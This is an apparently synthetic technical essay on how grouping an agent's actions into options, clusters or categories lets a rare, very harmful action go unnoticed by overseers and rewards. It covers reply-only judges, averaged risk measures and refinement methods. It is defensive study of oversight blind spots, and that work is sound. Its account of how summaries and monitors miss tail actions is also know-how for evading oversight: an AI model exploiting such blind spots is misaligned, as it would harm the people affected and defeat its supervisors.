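# How grouping actions can hide rare dangerous behaviour

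## Action groups, rare dangerous actions and the argument to be tested

An action group is any set or sequence of actions that a machine, or the people supervising it, treats as one thing. For example, a film service picks from "thrillers", a robot runs a routine for opening doors, and a company lets a software agent use any "read-only command". Grouping keeps decisions and supervision manageable, but a supervisor who deals only with the group may never notice an action in it that is far more harmful than the others and occurs very rarely.

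Much of the vocabulary for this problem comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error to collect reward. At each time step, a household robot in front of a closed door perceives the state of its surroundings and picks a primitive action, the smallest choice open to it, such as a slight turn of one joint. It then receives a number, the reward, and perceives a new state. The robot picks its actions according to a rule called a policy. *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (Sutton, Precup and Singh, 1999) defines a policy as giving every available primitive action a probability in each state. The robot may therefore act differently on two occasions in the same state, and an action can have a tiny but nonzero probability. The robot aims to maximise expected reward, which is an average over everything that might happen, with later rewards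 counting for less.

### Why systems group actions

The obvious way to choose an action is to score every available one and take the best. This takes one evaluation per action, as Dulac-Arnold, Evans and colleagues (2015) pointed out in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in Large Discrete Action Spaces*, and the recommender systems they had in mind handle hundreds of millions of items. The number of actions grows even faster when each action combines several choices. For example, there are about a million possible plans of twenty moves if each move is either right or down. Hoppe, Akkerman and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Grid*, work on problems with up to 10<sup>36</sup> actions, which no computer can list. Learning is also harder, because a policy that spreads its probability over so many actions gives each one almost none, and the training signal becomes very noisy.

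Both groups of researchers get round this by generalising. Their programs first output a point in a continuous space, then consider only the real actions near it. In such a space, what a program learns about one action also affects its estimates of nearby actions.

Human supervisors reach the limit much sooner. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that people cannot approve each action once agents run long chains of them, and recommends approval at defined checkpoints, live monitoring, batch review and help from other AI systems. Batch review already groups actions, so for large systems the practical question is mostly how to define the groups and how closely to examine the actions within them, rather than whether to group.

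### Three ways of grouping

One way to group actions is by similarity, usually with an algorithm, and the resulting group is called a cluster. *Understanding Structure of Concurrent Actions* (Moodley, Rosman and Hong, 2019) studied an agent in a small grid of rooms. The agent had six primitive actions (up, down, left, right, open, enter) and took two at a time. The researchers counted which pairs turned up in successful runs, then used a clustering algorithm to group actions that were "similar" in the sense of being often useful together. While exploring, the agent picked a cluster at random and then two actions from inside it, which helped it learn faster. The counts don't measure harm, so this kind of cluster gives no guarantee about how harmful its worst action could be.

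Actions can also form a group over time. Sutton and colleagues use the term option for a course of action that runs until it stops; other writers call it a skill or a macro action. An option has three parts:

- an initiation set, the states in which it may start;
- an internal policy, which picks the primitive actions while it runs;
- a termination condition, which gives the probability of stopping in each state.

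Their example is the option *open-the-door*. It can start only where there is a door. Under its internal policy, the robot reaches for the knob, grasps it and turns it, and the option ends when the robot recognises that the door is open. After each primitive action, the option either ends, with the probability that the termination condition gives for the new state, or continues. When it ends, the robot picks another option. A primitive action can be treated as an option that always lasts exactly one step.

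Options shorten planning. Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Temporal Structure*, note that hundreds of primitive steps may shrink to a handful of decisions. They add that human observers can follow "reach the stairs" far more easily than a list of forces on a robot's joints. But they compare options to layers of abstraction in software, which can give a programmer the broader picture while obscuring important details. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that an option "is not just a label", but a supervisor who approves an option by name is using it as one.

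The third way is to let a few representative actions stand for many. Poker programs do this with bets. In no-limit Texas hold'em, a player with 20,000 chips has about 20,000 possible actions. *Measuring the Size of Large No-Limit Poker Games* (2013) observes that distinguishing a $101 bet from a $99 bet brings little benefit with a stack of that size. A $100 bet can therefore represent both. The program in *Student of Games* (2021) has just three actions: fold, call and raise. This approach causes difficulty when the other player bets an amount that the program's designers left out. In an example from *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021), the nearest sizes on the program's list are 10,000 and 15,000, so it has to treat a bet of 12,000 as one or the other. Using representatives is closely related to clustering, and *Domain-Independent Game Abstraction using Word Embedding Techniques*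 (2026) reduces the problem of simplifying a game to how one clusters its actions. But a cluster can keep all its members available to the system, whereas a list of representatives drops most of them, even though an opponent can still play them.

Designers can mix these methods. Cannon and Şimşek (2025), in *Accelerating Task Generalisation with Multi-Level Skill Hierarchies*, cut the records of successful runs into short pieces, each containing a starting state and the few actions that followed. They clustered similar pieces and turned the most useful clusters into options. Such an option can cover different action sequences from different starting points and can call other options, so a single name may stand for a lot of varied behaviour.

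### The choice inside the group

Grouping actions splits one decision into two. In the options framework, a high-level policy picks the option, and the option's internal policy then picks each primitive action. This second decision is the within-group choice. Approving *open-the-door* settles only the first decision, so the internal policy can still choose how hard the robot pulls.

The action within a group can be chosen in different ways. The exploring agent of Moodley and colleagues chooses at random. So does the *Student of Games* program, which draws the size of its raise once per hand, between half the pot and the whole pot. In the system of Dulac-Arnold and colleagues, a learned estimator of long-term value, the critic, scores the actions nearest to the chosen point and takes the highest. In poker, the opponent decides which of the thousands of possible bets the program must interpret.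 How often a given member of a group comes up therefore depends on who or what is choosing, and it can change suddenly when that changes.

### What a verdict covers and what the judge can read

An overseer is any person, rule or model that approves, blocks, scores or reviews actions. Its unit of judgement is what one verdict covers, which can be a primitive action, a group of actions, a trajectory (the full record of actions and observations in one run) or a whole population of uses. This is easy to confuse with the detail seen, which is how much of the underlying behaviour the overseer can read before giving that verdict. Overseers often judge large units from short summaries, but they need not.

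Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, kept the unit fixed and varied the detail. At a simulated customer-support desk, an agent must verify the customer, look up the order, read the refund policy, confirm eligibility, refund the exact amount and reply. Mohammadi planted single faults in correct runs, producing 300 faulty runs alongside 100 clean ones. In 200 of the faulty runs, the final reply to the customer stayed exactly the same. One such fault was issuing a refund without checking eligibility.

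A language model then gave one verdict per run. When it read only the customer's request and the final reply, it flagged between 34% and 76% of those 200 faulty runs, depending on the type of fault. It flagged the matching clean runs just as often, because their requests and replies were identical. When the same model could read every step and was told to check each one, it flagged all 200 faulty runs and none of the 100 clean runs. The instruction mattered as well as the extra text. When the model could read every step but was asked only about the reply, the gap between its flag rates on faulty and clean runs fell from 100 percentage points to 69. Most of these figures come from one model and one artificial desk, but the failure of the reply-only judge is more general, because no judge can distinguish two runs that look the same to it.

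The same separation is possible before anything happens. Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, give each option a single safety score, built from the safety of its steps:

$$P(\text{safe} \mid s, o) = \mathbb{E}\left[\prod_{t} P(\text{safe} \mid s_t, a_t)\right]$$

Here $s$ is the state in which option $o$ starts, and $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and primitive action at step $t$. For one possible execution, the formula multiplies the probabilities that each step is safe, so ten steps that are each 99% safe score about 90%. It then averages this product over all the ways the option might unfold. The learner estimates this score from experience and picks low-scoring options less often. On the larger of two simulated city maps, a learner that built up its estimates while acting committed 87% fewer safety violations than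 one using the same options without the score.

Ascari and colleagues had a good reason to judge the whole option. A car that accelerates towards a green light may be safe at that moment but have too little room to stop when the light turns red. Step-by-step evaluation misses risk that builds up along a run, and *PASTABench* (2026), a test set of 1,139 agent trajectories, addresses this weakness. The drawback of judging whole runs is that the verdict usually arrives after the run is over. A large unit of judgement hides a dangerous action only when it is combined with too little detail.

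### A group of one hundred actions

Suppose a group contains 100 primitive actions. Ninety-nine of them cost 1 per use, and the other costs 10,000. The system chooses the expensive action once in every 10,000 uses of the group. The group could be a category of payment commands, for example, where almost every command costs the company a small fee and one empties an account.

The action with a cost of 10,000 is a dangerous tail action, meaning that it is rarely chosen and far more harmful than the others in its group. An overseer who watches the group at work will nearly always see a cost of 1, and the average cost per use is only about 2. The example also separates the size of the harm from its frequency, which people tend to merge. The size depends on the action and the situation, while the frequency depends on whatever chooses between actions within the group. An adversary who took over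 that choice could raise the frequency from one in 10,000 to every time.

### The argument in four premises

The claim under test is that grouping can let a dangerous tail action through without the overseer or the reward registering it. It rests on four premises:

1. The group contains an action far worse than the rest.
2. The overseer or the reward sees only the group, or a summary of it.
3. Chance, learning or an opponent can select the bad action.
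4. No finer check catches it.

All four have to hold for the same system at the same time. Showing that any one of them is false rules out this failure for that system, but not other failures, such as harm caused by a sequence of steps that are each harmless on their own.

To refute the premise that the group contains a far worse action, one would have to show that all its actions have nearly the same consequences in every state the system can reach. Checking typical states is not enough, because actions that are interchangeable there may not be in a rare state where the choice matters. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues warn that two actions can be close together in their action space yet differ sharply in certain states because one has "a particularly low long-term value".

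The premise about what the overseer sees has a cleaner test, which is in effect Mohammadi's. It replaces a harmless member of the group with the dangerous one, keeps everything else the same, and checks whether the overseer's input changes. If it does, the premise is false for that overseer, though the overseer may still reach the wrong verdict. Some of Mohammadi's planted faults added an invented promise to the reply, in one of four wordings. The step-checking model flagged one wording every time but the other three only once in 42 cases, even though the sentence was in its input.

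The usual reward for an option is the expected sum of the rewards along the way, so it includes the harm but averages it with other outcomes. Sutton and colleagues complain that, before the options framework, the theory of extended actions treated them as "indivisible and unknown units". This amounts to making the premise a mathematical assumption.

Only a reason why the bad action's probability is zero would refute the third premise, that the action can occur. One such reason would be a filter that removes the action before the system chooses. A clean record is weak evidence that the probability is zero. Mohammadi's step-checking judge raised no false alarms in 100 clean runs, but the 95% confidence interval for its true false-alarm rate still reaches 3.6%. Likewise, 100 uses of a group without an accident are compatible with an accident rate of 3.6%, which is 360 times the rate in the invented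 case. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) says of agents in general that one completed run can prove a task is feasible yet provide little evidence about tail risk. The action can also occur without the system choosing it. On one of the maps that Ascari and colleagues used, the environment forces the agent to repeat its previous move 30% of the time. Learning can make a rare action common if the action happens to earn reward, and an opponent who knows about the action may trigger it deliberately.

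The last premise fails if some check at the level of primitive actions stops the dangerous one, or at least records it. Such checks exist. For example, the critic of Dulac-Arnold and colleagues scores several neighbouring actions separately to avoid bad outliers. But a critic learns from the actions the system has taken and generalises between neighbours, so its score for an action that comes up once in 10,000 uses would rest largely on the 99 harmless ones. Written rules can miss whole types of fault. Mohammadi's eight-rule checker caught every fault of four types but none of the other two types. The option score of Ascari and colleagues uses every step but averages over executions, so a definite violation in one execution out of 10,000 lowers it by only 0.0001. Refuting this premise for a given system therefore requires testing the check on the dangerous action itself, because the existence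 of a finer check doesn't show that it would catch that action.

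## When two actions can safely be treated as one

If all the actions in a group have the same consequences, none can be far worse than the rest, so the first premise of the argument is false. Reinforcement learning researchers developed an exact definition of "the same consequences" to shrink large problems without changing their solutions.

### Exact equivalence

The definition applies to a Markov decision process, the standard model of a system that acts step by step. $R(s,a)$ is the reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $T(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability that state $s'$ follows. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to later rewards. The value of a policy is the expected sum of its discounted rewards.

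The simplest kind of equivalence, called bisimulation, groups states. Two states are bisimilar if every action earns the same reward in both and has the same probability of leading into each group of states, even if the individual next states differ (Rosas, 2026, *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion*).

A Markov decision process homomorphism extends the idea to actions. It gives every pair of a state and an action a label, and two pairs $(s,a)$ and $(t,b)$ may share a label only if

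$$R(s,a) = R(t,b) \quad\text{and}\quad \sum_{s' \in C} T(s' \mid s,a) = \sum_{s' \in C} T(s' \mid t,b) \ \text{ for every state group } C.$$

The label describes what an action does, so it can refer to different commands in different situations. In Rosas's example of walking, "advance the free leg" is a right-leg command when the left leg is planted and a left-leg command when the right leg is planted.

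When these equations hold, it doesn't matter which action in the group the system uses. *Investigating Intra-Abstraction Policies For Non-exact Abstraction Algorithms* (Schmöcker, Dockhorn and Rosenhahn, 2025) studies planning programs that choose at random within a group, and notes that the random choice does no harm when the equations hold. But the equations cover only what the model contains. If a model of payments has no variable for the recipient, a payment to a supplier and a payment to a thief can be exactly equivalent in it. The reward is also an expected value, so two actions with equal rewards can have different worst outcomes.

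Exact equivalence is also uncommon. Rosas computed it for three small test problems: moving through four rooms, driving a taxi, and fetching a key to open a door. Grouping bisimilar states did not shrink any of them. Homomorphisms reduced the number of state-action pairs to 95% of the original in the four rooms, 33% in the taxi problem and 20% in the key problem.

### Approximate equivalence

Most useful groups therefore contain actions that are only roughly alike. Ravindran and Barto, in *Approximate Homomorphisms*, worked out a version of the theory for this case, and Abel (2020), in *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, built on it. The simplified model gives each group one reward $\bar R$ and one set of transition probabilities $\bar T$, which are weighted averages over the group's members. Two numbers then measure how badly these averages can misrepresent a member:

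$$K_r = \max_{s,a} \left| R(s,a) - \bar R \right|, \qquad K_p = \max_{s,a} \sum_{C} \left| \sum_{s' \in C} T(s' \mid s,a) - \bar T(C) \right|$$

$K_r$ is the reward gap, the largest difference between any action's reward in any state and the figure for its group. $K_p$ is the transition gap. For each state and action, it adds up the differences in the probability of reaching each state group $C$, and it then takes the largest such total. The value loss $L$ is how far the best policy built from the groups falls short of the best policy overall, in the state where the shortfall is greatest. It has an upper bound:

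$$L \le \frac{2}{1-\gamma}\left(K_r + \frac{\gamma R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\cdot\frac{K_p}{2}\right)$$

$R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward. The factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ appears because the same error can recur at every step. The transition gap has a second such factor because one wrong transition can affect all the rewards that follow.

Abel also proves bounds under three other conditions, which protect much less against bad actions. They require only that each group of states has at least one option resembling the best one in its long-term value, in its rewards and transitions, or in where and when it ends. For example, if every state group has an option within $\varepsilon_Q$ of the best long-term value, the loss is at most $\varepsilon_Q/(1-\gamma)$. A robot with one perfect option for leaving a room and another that sends it down the stairs meets this condition with $\varepsilon_Q = 0$.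 These bounds apply to the best policy the options allow, which a learner may not find. In Abel's test in a grid of four rooms, adding options made four learning algorithms find worse policies from the same amount of practice, although every set of options allowed a near-optimal one.

### What one bad action does to the bound

The homomorphism condition is the relevant one for a rare, dangerous action because only it restricts every action. Take again the group of 100 actions, where 99 have a reward of −1 and the other has a reward of −10,000, and suppose they all lead to the same next state, so $K_p$ is zero. If the simplified model weights the actions by how often the system uses them, the group's reward is about −2 and the reward gap is 9,998. With $\gamma = 0.95$, the bound on the value loss is $40 \times 9{,}998$, or about 400,000.

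Choosing a harmless action at every step costs 20 in total, after discounting, and choosing the disastrous one at every step costs 200,000. The largest possible loss is the difference, 199,980. The bound is about twice that, so it guarantees nothing. Changing the weights doesn't make it useful. The gap is smallest when the group's cost is halfway between the extremes, at 5,000.5, and the bound then exactly equals the largest possible loss. If the designer removes the one bad action from the group, the bound falls to zero.

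This sensitivity is useful because the maximum reflects the bad action no matter how rarely the system picks it, whereas the average cost barely does. But the bound only works as a warning if someone includes the bad action when computing it.

### Similar features, different consequences

A finer measure than the two gaps is the bisimulation distance, which compares two state-action pairs by what follows from them:

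$$d\big((s,a),(t,b)\big) = |R(s,a) - R(t,b)| + \gamma\, W\big(T(\cdot \mid s,a),\, T(\cdot \mid t,b)\big)$$

Here $W$ is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution of next states into the other. The distances between next states come from the same kind of formula, so $d$ accounts for consequences many steps later. According to *A Foundational Theory of Quantitative Abstraction* (2025), grouping states that lie within $\varepsilon$ of each other loses at most $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$ in value. Taylor, Precup and Panangaden (2008) defined a version that matches different actions across states, and proved that it gives tighter bounds than comparing only identical actions.

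Computing this distance requires the rewards and transition probabilities of every action, which designers of large systems rarely have. They often group actions by features instead. The k-means algorithm, for example, places a chosen number of centres among the items, then repeatedly assigns each item to its nearest centre and moves each centre to the average of its items. The features may be an embedding, a list of numbers that a neural network learns for each action from logs of past use. These methods capture how similar actions typically are, but an action that rarely appears in the logs gets its position mostly from the actions it superficially resembles.

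Zhou and Mannor (2025), in *Representative Action Selection for Large Action Space*, illustrate this style of grouping with a pharmacy that can stock only a few of the many drugs available. They assume that drugs with similar compositions have similar effects. In the basic version of their model, the distance between two drugs is the root-mean-square difference in their benefit across patients, and the differences follow a bell curve. A difference thousands of times larger than the typical one would almost never occur, so the model excludes dangerous tail actions by assumption. Their newer version allows other distributions, but only ones with similarly thin tails.

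Zhou and Mannor's measure of success has the same limitation. It is regret, the gap between the best drug in existence and the best drug in stock, and their method may ignore clusters that seldom contain the best drug for anyone. That suits a pharmacist who will find the best drug in stock for each patient, but adding a lethal drug to an otherwise adequate stock does not increase regret.

Suppose the pharmacy compares two antibiotics of the same class, in the same dose and form and at the same price. Both cure the infection, but one patient in 10,000 has a fatal reaction to the second. The distance between their recorded features is zero. The bisimulation distance is also zero for an ordinary patient, but if recovery and death are 10,000 apart, it is $0.95 \times 10{,}000 = 9{,}500$ for a susceptible one. The average over all patients is only 0.95. A log of 1,000 prescriptions of the second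 drug also has a 90% chance of containing no fatal reactions. An algorithm using such a log would have no evidence for separating the two drugs.

Some systems group actions by their effects. *Learning Abstract World Models for Value-preserving Planning with Options* (2024) describes earlier work in which robots clustered the effects of their motor skills to obtain symbols for planning. This avoids assuming that actions that look alike have the same effects, but a robot can cluster only effects it has already produced.

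Even programs that compare rewards and transitions directly can group actions whose rare outcomes differ. Schmöcker and colleagues studied planning programs that search through possible futures and group two actions if their rewards differ by at most one threshold and their transition probabilities by at most another. The transition measure adds up the absolute differences in each outcome's probability, so it ranges from 0 to 2. At a threshold of 0.2, an action with a 10% chance of disaster can share a group with an action that has none. Another variant ignores any outcome whose probability is below a set fraction of the most likely outcome's. At a fraction of 0.1, the comparison leaves out a disaster with a probability of one in 10,000.

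Designers accept such settings because coarse groups often improve average performance. The best-scoring configuration in these experiments set one of the two thresholds to infinity, which switches that test off. With coarser groups, the program also has to choose between members of the same group more often. In a problem called Game of Life, it never had to make such a choice at the strictest setting, but it did in 84% of its decisions when the transition threshold was 1.6. In a traffic-crossing problem, it had to do so in 88% of its decisions even at the strictest setting.

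In a small example from Schmöcker and colleagues, two grouped actions give rewards of 1.0 and 1.1. A program that picks between them at random averages 1.05 and never settles on the better one. The researchers replaced the random choice with a rule that keeps a separate record for each action and favours those that have done well or have had few trials. This rule beat random choice in eight of 14 problems and did about equally well in the other six. It keeps the benefits of grouping while still distinguishing between the grouped actions, and because the trials take place inside a simulated search, a disastrous one harms nobody.

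### Does a worst-case bound already solve the problem?

A defender of the theory can reply that all these difficulties come from ignoring it. If $K_r$ and $K_p$ are true maxima over every state and action, then a small bound proves that no member of the group is much worse than the others. This holds even if an adversary chooses within the group, and without any monitoring.

This is mathematically correct, and designers can use it if they have a limit that holds for untried actions as well as familiar ones. For example, if a payment service rejects every transfer above $50, the direct loss from a single transfer can't exceed $50, even if nobody has ever sent one like it. The rules of a board game can also serve this purpose, because a program can use them to work out the result of a legal move without playing it against anyone.

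Elsewhere the constants have to come from data, and the largest gap among the actions tried may be far below the largest gap overall. Rosas proves a result about when an average can replace the maximum. If the average gap is $\bar\Delta$ and the least frequent state has probability $\mu_{\min}$, the largest gap is at most $\bar\Delta/\mu_{\min}$. The same formula works for actions. In the group of 100, measured against the ordinary cost of 1, the average gap is about 1 and the bad action has probability 1/10,000. The formula gives a largest gap of about 10,000, which matches the actual one.

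But the person applying the formula must already know both numbers. Someone watching the group needs to observe about 30,000 uses for a 95% chance of seeing the bad action at least once. Until it appears, the measured average gap is zero, so the formula gives a worst gap of zero too. If the system never takes an action, that action's probability in the data is zero and the formula gives no bound. Assuming that similar actions have similar consequences would provide one, but the antibiotics example shows how that assumption can fail.

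In *Approximate Equivalence of Markov Decision Processes*, Even-Dar and Mansour proved that finding the smallest model approximately equivalent to a fully known one is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in every case. They also gave an efficient algorithm for checking whether two given models are exactly equivalent.

### Guaranteeing one good option

Recent work tries to give guarantees without requiring all members of a group to be alike. *Realizable Abstractions* (Cipollone, Iocchi and Leonetti, 2025) starts with a simplified model of movement between large areas, such as the rooms of a building. An abstract action such as "go from the hall to the kitchen" is realizable if at least one option does nearly as well in the detailed world as the simplified model predicts. The option's reward may fall short by at most $\alpha$, and its discounted chance of reaching each of the other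 rooms by at most $\beta$, with both quantities scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The option must meet these limits from every point where the agent can enter the hall, but it may do better than predicted.

Suppose the hall has one entrance 11 steps from the kitchen and another 21 steps away. With $\gamma = 0.95$, the discounted chances of reaching the kitchen are 0.57 and 0.34. If the simplified model predicts 0.6 for both, the prediction is close for the nearer entrance but much too high for the farther one, so a strict $\beta$ rules it out.

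If every abstract action is realizable, the value that the agent obtains falls short of the simplified model's prediction by at most

$$\frac{\alpha}{(1-\gamma)^2} + \frac{\beta n}{(1-\gamma)^2(1-\bar\gamma)}$$

where $n$ is the number of areas and $\bar\gamma$ is the simplified model's own discount factor. The number of detailed states doesn't appear, so it can be infinite. Every exact homomorphism satisfies the conditions with $\alpha = \beta = 0$, and so do some groupings that are not homomorphisms.

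This approach is attractive when a rare action is dangerous, because the system commits to one particular option. Other ways of getting to the kitchen may be terrible, but that doesn't matter if the system never uses them. The approach disputes the third premise, that the system can select the bad action, but not the first.

The protection is weaker while the agent is learning. For practical reasons, Cipollone and colleagues then let the option meet its limits on average over the entry points rather than at each one. An option that works perfectly except from one entry point in 10,000, where it fails completely, has an average shortfall of at most 0.0001. Their algorithm also starts with optimistic rewards for options it hasn't learned, which encourages the agent to try them. It lowers a reward only after learning the option and estimating its value. Learning happens in a simulator, so a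 disaster there is harmless, but if the simulator leaves out the disaster, the algorithm can't correct the reward.

### Would refinement find the dangerous action?

Another possibility is to start with coarse groups and split them when necessary. Rosas proposes a rule for when to do so, based on a bound that divides the error in the agent's value estimates into two parts:

$$\text{value error} \le \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\left(\text{learning error} + \text{abstraction error}\right)$$

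The learning error measures how much the estimates still change when the agent updates them. The abstraction error measures how much the grouping distorts consequences, using distances like the one above. While the learning error is larger, more practice with the current groups is worthwhile. Once it falls to the size of the abstraction error, the program moves to finer groups. The groups are "soft", meaning a state-action pair can belong to several with different probabilities.

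In the three test problems, the program reached optimal performance with an effective number of state-action labels that was only 32%, 16% and 13% of the original. It needed far fewer labels than exact equivalence requires because a program can act optimally without knowing exactly how bad the alternatives are. This supports using the method for efficiency but raises doubt about using it to find dangerous actions.

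Whether the rule would isolate a dangerous tail action depends largely on how the program weights the actions. The theorem uses the worst case over states, but Rosas's program uses an average distortion, which takes less computation. In the experiments, the program knew all the rewards and transitions in advance and weighted every state-action pair equally. Under those conditions, the action with the 10,000 penalty would make up 1% of its group and raise the average distortion from zero to about 100. A large abstraction error triggers refinement early, so the program would probably separate the action from the rest.

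The method also allows weights taken from the agent's history. With those weights, the same action would add only about 1 to the average if the agent had chosen it once in 10,000 times, and nothing if the agent had never tried it. The program deletes any group whose total weight is below 1/10,000. In the three test problems, every state-action pair had more weight than that, so the program couldn't delete a group that held a whole pair. With weights from history, though, it could delete a group that contained only the dangerous action.

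The learning error doesn't help much either, because the program calculates it from the value of the best action in each state. A terrible action is never the best, so the program can be badly wrong about it and still appear to have finished learning. Two actions that belong to the same groups in the same proportions also receive identical scores, and Rosas's program then takes whichever comes first in its list. A dangerous action listed first could become the agent's regular choice.

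Older methods split groups for other reasons. In counterexample-guided refinement, which Rosas cites as a precursor, a verification program searches for a run that breaks a stated requirement and refines the grouping when the check fails. This suits rare dangerous actions better because the search doesn't depend on how often the agent takes them, but the model must include the harm. In the pharmacy, a search could find the drug that causes the fatal reaction only if someone had already recorded that the reaction exists.

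## Why an average over a group understates the worst cases

Designers can rarely prove that the members of a group are alike, so it matters what the overseer sees of them. The argument's second premise is that oversight or reward is based only on the group as a whole or a summary of it. An average is a natural summary because it needs only one number per group and is easy to understand.

In the group of 100 actions, where one use in 10,000 is a disaster, the average cost per use is

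$$0.9999 \times 1 + 0.0001 \times 10{,}000 = 1.9999,$$

or about 2. Now compare a second group, in which every action costs 3. An overseer who goes by averages will rate the second group as worse, although it never costs more than 3 and the first can cost 10,000. An alarm set at an average of 2.5 would go off for the harmless group and not for the dangerous one.

### Measuring the worst cases

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average loss over a stated worst fraction of cases. In the dangerous group, the worst 0.01% of uses each cause a loss of 10,000, so the CVaR at that fraction is 10,000. Replacing each use's loss with the group's average before calculating CVaR gives every use the same loss of about 2, so the CVaR is also about 2. This lowers the measured risk by a factor of about 5,000, although the system's behaviour hasn't changed.

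The average loss over the worst uses depends on what fraction of uses is included. Out of 10,000 uses, the worst 1% are the one disaster and 99 ordinary uses, and their average loss is about 101. The average falls to about 21 for the worst 5%, and to the overall mean of 2 when all uses are included.

Costs that take only a few values need some care. Mulumudi, Aminian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk*, give two formulas. One averages all costs at or above a threshold called the value at risk, which is the lowest cost that all but the worst fraction $\alpha$ of cases stay within. For $\alpha = 0.01\%$ the threshold here is 1, because exactly 99.99% of uses cost 1. But every use costs at least 1, so this formula averages all of them and returns 2. The other formula works for any costs with a finite mean:

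$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(C) = \min_t \left\{ t + \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(C-t)_+\big] \right\}$$

Here $C$ is the loss from one use, and $(C-t)_+$ is the amount by which it exceeds $t$, or zero if it doesn't. With $t = 1$, the expression is $1 + 10{,}000 \times 0.0001 \times 9{,}999 = 10{,}000$, and no other $t$ gives less. *Risk management using conditional Value-at-Risk* describes CVaR as splitting the "atom" of probability at the threshold, which means that when many cases tie at the threshold, CVaR counts only enough of them to fill the fraction.

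### Averaging never raises the measured risk

The drop from 10,000 to 2 is an instance of a general result. Huang (2026), in *A Unified Theory of Scale*, studies data that agencies release by zone, such as health statistics for each census tract. Replacing every value in a zone with the zone's average is the same operation as replacing the cost of every action with its group's average. Huang shows that it always makes the distribution smaller in convex order. A variable $Y$ is smaller than $X$ in this order if the two have the same mean and

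$$\mathbb{E}[\varphi(Y)] \le \mathbb{E}[\varphi(X)] \quad \text{for every convex function } \varphi.$$

The graph of a convex function curves upwards or runs straight. Squaring is an example, and it penalises one large cost more than many small costs with the same total. In the dangerous group, the average of the squared costs is about 10,001, while the square of the average cost is 4.

A risk measure is consistent with convex order if it never assigns more risk to the smaller of two distributions. Blier-Wong and Lauzier (2026), in *Comonotonic improvement under feasibility constraints*, list many measures that qualify, including CVaR, which they call expected shortfall. For any such measure $\rho$,

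$$\rho\big(\mathbb{E}[C \mid G]\big) \le \rho(C),$$

where $\mathbb{E}[C \mid G]$ is the average cost in the group $G$ to which the action belongs. This property is dilatation monotonicity. Rahsepar and Xanthos (2020), in *On the Extension Property of Dilatation Monotone Risk Measures*, define it for every division into finitely many groups that each have a nonzero probability.

In finance this property is desirable, which Rahsepar and Xanthos explain by the belief that "balancing out should never increase the involved risk". If an insurer charges all its customers the average loss and covers their actual losses, each customer's cost is the average, so the lower figure is correct. An overseer who averages a log of actions changes only the log. Somebody still bears the loss of 10,000, so the lower figure is a measurement error.

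The proof for CVaR uses only the formula above and a simple case of Jensen's inequality, which states that a convex function of an average is never more than the average of the function's values. Let $M$ be the average cost of an action's group, and take any threshold $t$.

1. The excess $(C-t)_+$ of a single cost is at least $C-t$, and it is also at least zero. Averaged over the uses of one group, the excess is therefore at least $M-t$ and at least zero, which means that it is at least $(M-t)_+$.
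2. This is true of every group, so it is true of the average over all groups: $\mathbb{E}[(M-t)_+] \le \mathbb{E}[(C-t)_+]$.
3. Dividing both sides by $\alpha$ and adding $t$ produces the expression in the CVaR formula, once for the group averages and once for the individual costs. At every $t$, the expression for the averages is no larger.
4. At the $t$ that minimises the expression for the individual costs, that expression equals their CVaR. The expression for the averages is no larger there, and its own minimum can only be lower still. The CVaR of the averages is therefore at most the CVaR of the costs.

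With $t = 5$, for example, the average excess of the individual costs is about 1, all of it from the disaster. Averaging the disaster with the ordinary costs of 1 gives a group average of 2, which doesn't exceed 5, so the group's excess is zero.

The proof holds for any way of grouping the actions, including clusters of similar items and categories of commands. It requires a finite mean, and each group's average must weight the actions by how often the system uses them. An overseer who instead counts each of the 100 actions once gets an average of about 101. That is higher than both the true mean and the CVaR of 21 for the worst 5% of uses, so the inequality fails.

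Smaller groups reduce the understatement, but slowly. Suppose the system uses the 99 harmless actions equally often. If the disastrous action shares a group with 49 of them, the group's average cost is about 3. With nine others it is about 12, and with only one other it is still only about 99. The average reaches 10,000 only when the disastrous action has a group to itself. Merging all the actions into one group leaves only the overall mean, and none of the consistent risk measures that Liebrich (2022) considers in *Risk Sharing Under Heterogeneous Beliefs Without Convexity* can give a lower value.

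### When the mean is enough

Averaging within groups leaves the overall mean unchanged, so it doesn't hurt an overseer who cares only about expected cost. Such an overseer would be right to prefer the dangerous group, because a million uses of it cost about 2 million, including the cost of about 100 disasters, while a million uses of the harmless group cost 3 million.

The figure of 10,000 is supposed to express how bad the disaster is. An overseer who thinks one disaster is worse than 10,000 small costs can therefore keep using averages by entering a higher figure or penalising large costs more than proportionally. However, the penalty has to be applied before averaging. Squaring each cost and then averaging gives 10,001 for the dangerous group and 9 for the harmless one. Averaging first and then squaring gives 4 and 9, so the harmless group looks worse again.

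Huang proves that if the data can be divided as finely as one likes, a statistic that stays the same however the groups are drawn can depend only on the overall mean. Correlations, for example, can change with the grouping. In a simulation, Huang combined 400 small areas into 20 connected zones in two different ways. The correlation between the same two variables was +0.35 in the underlying data, +0.66 with one set of zones and −0.95 with the other. A company that chooses its own categories therefore has considerable freedom over the figures it reports, apart from the mean.

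But even the mean is reliable only while the choice within the group stays the same. If the disastrous action's share rises from 0.01% to 1%, the mean becomes

$$0.99 \times 1 + 0.01 \times 10{,}000 = 100.99.$$

The group still has the same label and the same 100 members, so an overseer who approved it based on the old average has no sign that anything has changed. This could happen without an attack. Each action gets a 1% share if the system picks at random from the group, as the exploring agent of Moodley and colleagues did with its clusters.

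A much smaller change would reverse the comparison with the harmless group. If $p$ is the disastrous action's share, the mean is $1 + 9{,}999p$, which passes 3 when $p$ is about one in 5,000. That is only double the original share, and the doubling is hard to notice because the number of disasters varies by chance. In 10,000 uses, a group at the original rate has two or more disasters 26% of the time, and a group at the doubled rate has fewer than two 41% of the time.

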